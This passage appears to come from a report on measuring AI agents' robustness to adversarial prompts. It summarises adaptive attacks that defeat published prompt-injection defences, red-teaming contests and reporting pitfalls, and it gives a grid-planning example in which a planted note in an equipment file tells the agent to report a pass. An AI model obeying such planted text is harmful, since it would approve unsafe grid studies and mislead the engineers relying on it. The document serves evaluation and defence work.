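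*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes a similar problem with test items that experts write for their own field. These items tend to focus on difficulties that researchers have already studied, so they help diagnose known weaknesses but make a poor general test.

Knowing the system gives developers one big advantage as attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, since its author is often best placed to find the weak points. But outsiders are likely to try different things, so they can find cases the developer never considered without being cleverer.

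### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models and agents. The defences variously add instructions, retrain the model, filter suspicious text or rely on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. In the original evaluations, which used fixed lists of attacks or fairly weak automated ones, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Attacks on one defence had originally succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. With an adaptive search, the rate was 96%.

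The table gives their AgentDojo results for one model, GPT-5 Mini. The search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 75% | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
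| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. Under the search, the defences' results differed somewhat, though some of the differences may be due to chance.

The Protect AI filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 72% to 42%. A defence can look good in an attack test partly because it stops the agent from doing its job, and only a separate score on ordinary tasks shows this.

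The last column makes the agents look easier to break than they were, because it leaves out scenarios where the search failed. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800 queries.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, the participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people attacked each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

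Participants beat every challenge in the contest, but most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with three of the defences, only 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions worked.

Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON running on another model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked.

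These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak. They are less useful for judging how well the defences protect against an attacker with little time or money, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large resources. Some of the 12 defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank all 12.

### New attacks on held-out tasks

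CAISI designed its tests more carefully than most. It used AgentDojo with an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks. The team developed them on a random subset of the tasks in one office environment and tested them on held-out tasks. This works like a locked test set, but applied to attackers instead of agent developers, and it prevents attackers from overstating an attack that works only on the tasks they practised on.

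The strongest new attack had an 81% success rate on the held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, though nobody had designed them for those environments. The 11% was evidence that the model had become better at resisting known attacks, but it was a poor forecast of what would happen when someone studied the new model.

CAISI then chose five harmful actions and tried each attack 25 times. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some actions must have been much harder to induce than others. The actions also differed in how harmful they were. One was sending an innocuous email to a stranger and another was downloading and running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends looking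 at the success rate for each action as well as the average.

### Public contests

The best-known public test of this kind is the Agent Red Teaming competition, which ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and the organisers offered $171,800 in prizes.

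That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's main figure is 12.7% of user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Participants also broke every model on every kind of target behaviour, a success rate of 100% by that measure. The organisers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Most models failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 queries.

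*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest from the same company, Gray Swan. Its 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models by planting text in material the agents would read. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

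The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because the average includes attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

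Red-teaming contests have become more useful as models have improved. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that leading models increasingly resist existing lists of attacks, so those lists measure security less well. People who adapt their attacks still find failures, and how many they find differs sharply between models.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) combines outside attackers with sealed test scenarios. The organisers wrote the scenarios, and outsiders submitted 21 programs that attack an agent and 20 that defend one. Entrants worked on ten development scenarios, and the organisers scored their programs on 21 others, with at most ten rounds per battle. Those limits make the result much easier to interpret than a count of successes from people with unlimited attempts.

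The scenarios varied widely in difficulty. In a trial with the organisers' own attacker and defender, the attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and failed in all 50 battles in three others. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the organisers include.

### Zero successes on newer models

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%, much lower than the 11.7% from 24 passes. That bound would apply only to scenarios and attacks like the ones tested. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

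An attack success rate of zero in one setting may not carry over to another, as results for an earlier model show. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

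Models are getting better at resisting adversarial prompts, but adaptive attacks are still harder to stop. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes against Opus 4.8 and two Fable models, while attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed.

### An agent with no obvious attacker

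Most of these tests assume that someone wants to steal data or cause damage. Users of an agent like Grid-Mind, such as a grid engineer asking about a solar farm, want correct answers, but they can still cause failures without meaning to. Outsiders are good at writing the kinds of request that developers don't foresee, so their prompts can help expose these failures too.

| What makes the prompt hard | Example | What the agent should do |
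|---|---|---|
| Misleading units | "Connect a 50 MVA wind farm at bus 60." | Ask for the power in megawatts |
| Conflicting instructions | The message asks for 40 MW and the attached form for 60 MW | Ask which is right |
| Unfamiliar phrasing | "We want to put a server hall by bus 31, thirty megs or so." | Treat it as a load and confirm the amount |
| Hostile text in a file | A note in an equipment list tells the agent to report a pass | Ignore the note and tell the user about it |

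The first example is easy to get wrong because MVA measures apparent power, which is often larger than the real power in megawatts. At a typical power factor of 0.9, a 50 MVA plant delivers 45 MW. An agent that reads the number as megawatts would model the wrong plant, even if the rest of its study were correct.

Unfamiliar phrasing already caused errors during Grid-Mind's development, when the agent sometimes treated "data center" as a separate type of connection instead of a load. The check for invented numbers looks for fixed patterns, such as a figure followed by "MW", and Shamseldein warns that it may miss figures that a model phrases more conversationally. His test of the safeguards found no invented numbers, but it relied on the same check and could have missed some.

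Hostile text is a plausible risk for Grid-Mind, which loads its network models from files and has a tool that can return raw equipment data to the language model. If some of that data comes from another company, the utility doesn't control what it contains. Applicants also have money at stake, and because Grid-Mind reserves some studies for plants with inverters, an applicant might gain from a description that leaves the type of connection unclear.

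The utility should measure these problems in different ways. Mixed-up units and odd phrasing occur in everyday work, so engineers at other utilities could supply a sample of real requests, and the utility could measure how often the agent fails on them. For hostile text, it should measure how long a capable person needs to make the agent approve something it shouldn't. Security testers will need a grid engineer's help, because they may not recognise a wrong study.

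### What happens when failure decides which prompts go in

The main objection to adversarial test sets is that choosing prompts because they cause failures makes the score hard to interpret. Researchers debated this well before agents became common, and Adversarial NLI (ANLI) was one of the main datasets they argued about. In each ANLI item, a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement is true, false or uncertain given the passage.

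Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the *Adversarial NLI* dataset in three rounds. They paid people to write statements that a particular model would misjudge, had other people check the answers, and kept only the confirmed failures in the test set. The first round's model, a version of BERT, therefore scored 0% on that round's test, compared with 91.3% on an ordinary test of the same skill.

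RoBERTa, another model trained on the same data, scored 92.6% on the ordinary test, only 1.3 points higher than BERT. On the test built against BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored close to zero. RoBERTa was probably the better model, but most of that gap exists because the writers had been trying to fool BERT.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose outsiders collect 100 prompts that break one grid agent, then run them on an equally good agent that makes different mistakes. The first agent scores zero because the prompts were chosen for breaking it, and the second might score 60. A buyer who saw only those scores would choose the second agent, even though it is no better.

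Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this distortion more systematically. They used 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of four existing datasets, then tested all the models on the rest. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly on items it had been used to select. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "hard" items may not have had a clear right answer.

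Bowman and Dahl add that this kind of selection can remove skills from a test. If the target model handles a common type of request perfectly, the test keeps no items of that type, and a later model could lose the skill without scoring lower. Developers may also score well with a model that makes different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer.

Attack lists have this weakness too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all their models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A team could therefore make the same agent look almost invulnerable or badly exposed by choosing which model's attacks to put on the list.

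These problems don't justify giving up adversarial prompts, though they are good reasons not to substitute them for an ordinary test. Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest frequent tests on a conventional benchmark together with periodic contests, in which the organisers compare how hard it is to find failures in each system. ANLI recorded similar measures of difficulty. Writers made an average of 3.4 tries per passage against the first model and 6.4 against the stronger models of the second round, and the average time per confirmed error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. Those figures compare the models more fairly than scores on a test built to defeat one of them, although the writers may also have changed between rounds.

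### When attack success rates are comparable

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least six published attack success rates from tests by Gray Swan. Three come from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the others come from a separate benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the test counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the contest | 0.5% |
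| Reruns of attacks that had already broken some model in the contest | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack on the benchmark | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten attempts on the benchmark | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios that someone broke at least once | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts on the benchmark | 63% |

These rates don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different scenarios and attacks and the rates measure different things. A company that quoted 0.5% for its own agent and 63% for a competitor's could make two equally secure products look very different.

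The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt, so testers have to measure it directly. If each attempt on the benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 38% of the time, and 100 attempts would do so 99% of the time. The actual rate after 100 attempts was 63%, presumably because the agent was vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others.

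Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found mismatched comparisons of this kind in published research. One paper reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new attack got 392 attempts at each request and was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older one got one final attempt. An attack with only a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older model 50 times each and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them, so much of an attack's apparent success can come from repeated attempts rather than from its method.

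Even rates with the same attempt budget can mislead if the grader makes different errors on different systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

A grader's true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two agents both succeed 50% of the time. If the grader has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first agent's replies, the measured success rate is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second agent's replies, the measured success rate is 46%. The first agent appears much less secure, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

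False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed and the grader wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 3%, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes. When an agent resists most attacks, evaluators should check every apparent success by hand.

Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that a published test treated as forbidden, and found that answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case. For a grid agent, a needless question and an unsafe approval are both errors, but a combined count of the two would be useless.

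### What to report

A developer who publishes an adversarial result should say who wrote the prompts, what they knew, how many attempts they had and when they stopped. The developer should also report the ordinary score alongside it, measured on a separate set of requests. The table shows what is known about Grid-Mind's slice and a made-up example of a fuller test by outsiders.

| | Grid-Mind's slice | A test by outsiders |
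|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Apparently the developer, or software he set up | Three grid engineers and three security testers, all from outside the company |
| What they knew | Not stated | The user manual and the list of tools, but not the harness's code or instructions |
| What they saw | Not stated | Each reply and tool call |
| Attempt budget | A fixed set of 24 scenarios | Up to 200 attempts at each of 20 stated failures |
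| Stopping rule | The end of the set | The first confirmed failure, or 200 attempts |
| Who decided | The harness's scoring program | Two engineers who didn't write the prompts |
| Adversarial result | No failures in 24 | 7 of the 20 failures produced |
| Ordinary requests | 31 of 32 controls passed, from the same suite | 174 of 207 sealed requests handled correctly |

The rule for when testers stop can substantially change the reported success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. A lucky tester who succeeds on the second try reports 50%. Averaged over many testers, the reported rate would be about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. A better measure is how many of the stated failures the testers had produced by the 1st, 10th, 50th and 200th attempt. Failures they never produced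 should stay in the table as "none in 200 attempts", because leaving them out makes the agent look easier to break than it is.

The attempt budget should also reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make. If an agent locks an account after five suspicious requests, the success rate at 200 attempts matters less, unless the attacker can open new accounts. If the agent reads thousands of outside documents a day, even a 0.5% success rate could matter.

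The report should list each type of failure separately with its consequences, as CAISI recommends. Getting a grid agent to approve an unsafe connection after two hours of work is a more serious finding than getting it to format a table badly after two minutes. Once the developers have read the prompts and fixed the faults, those prompts join the internal list, and the next adversarial test will need new ones.
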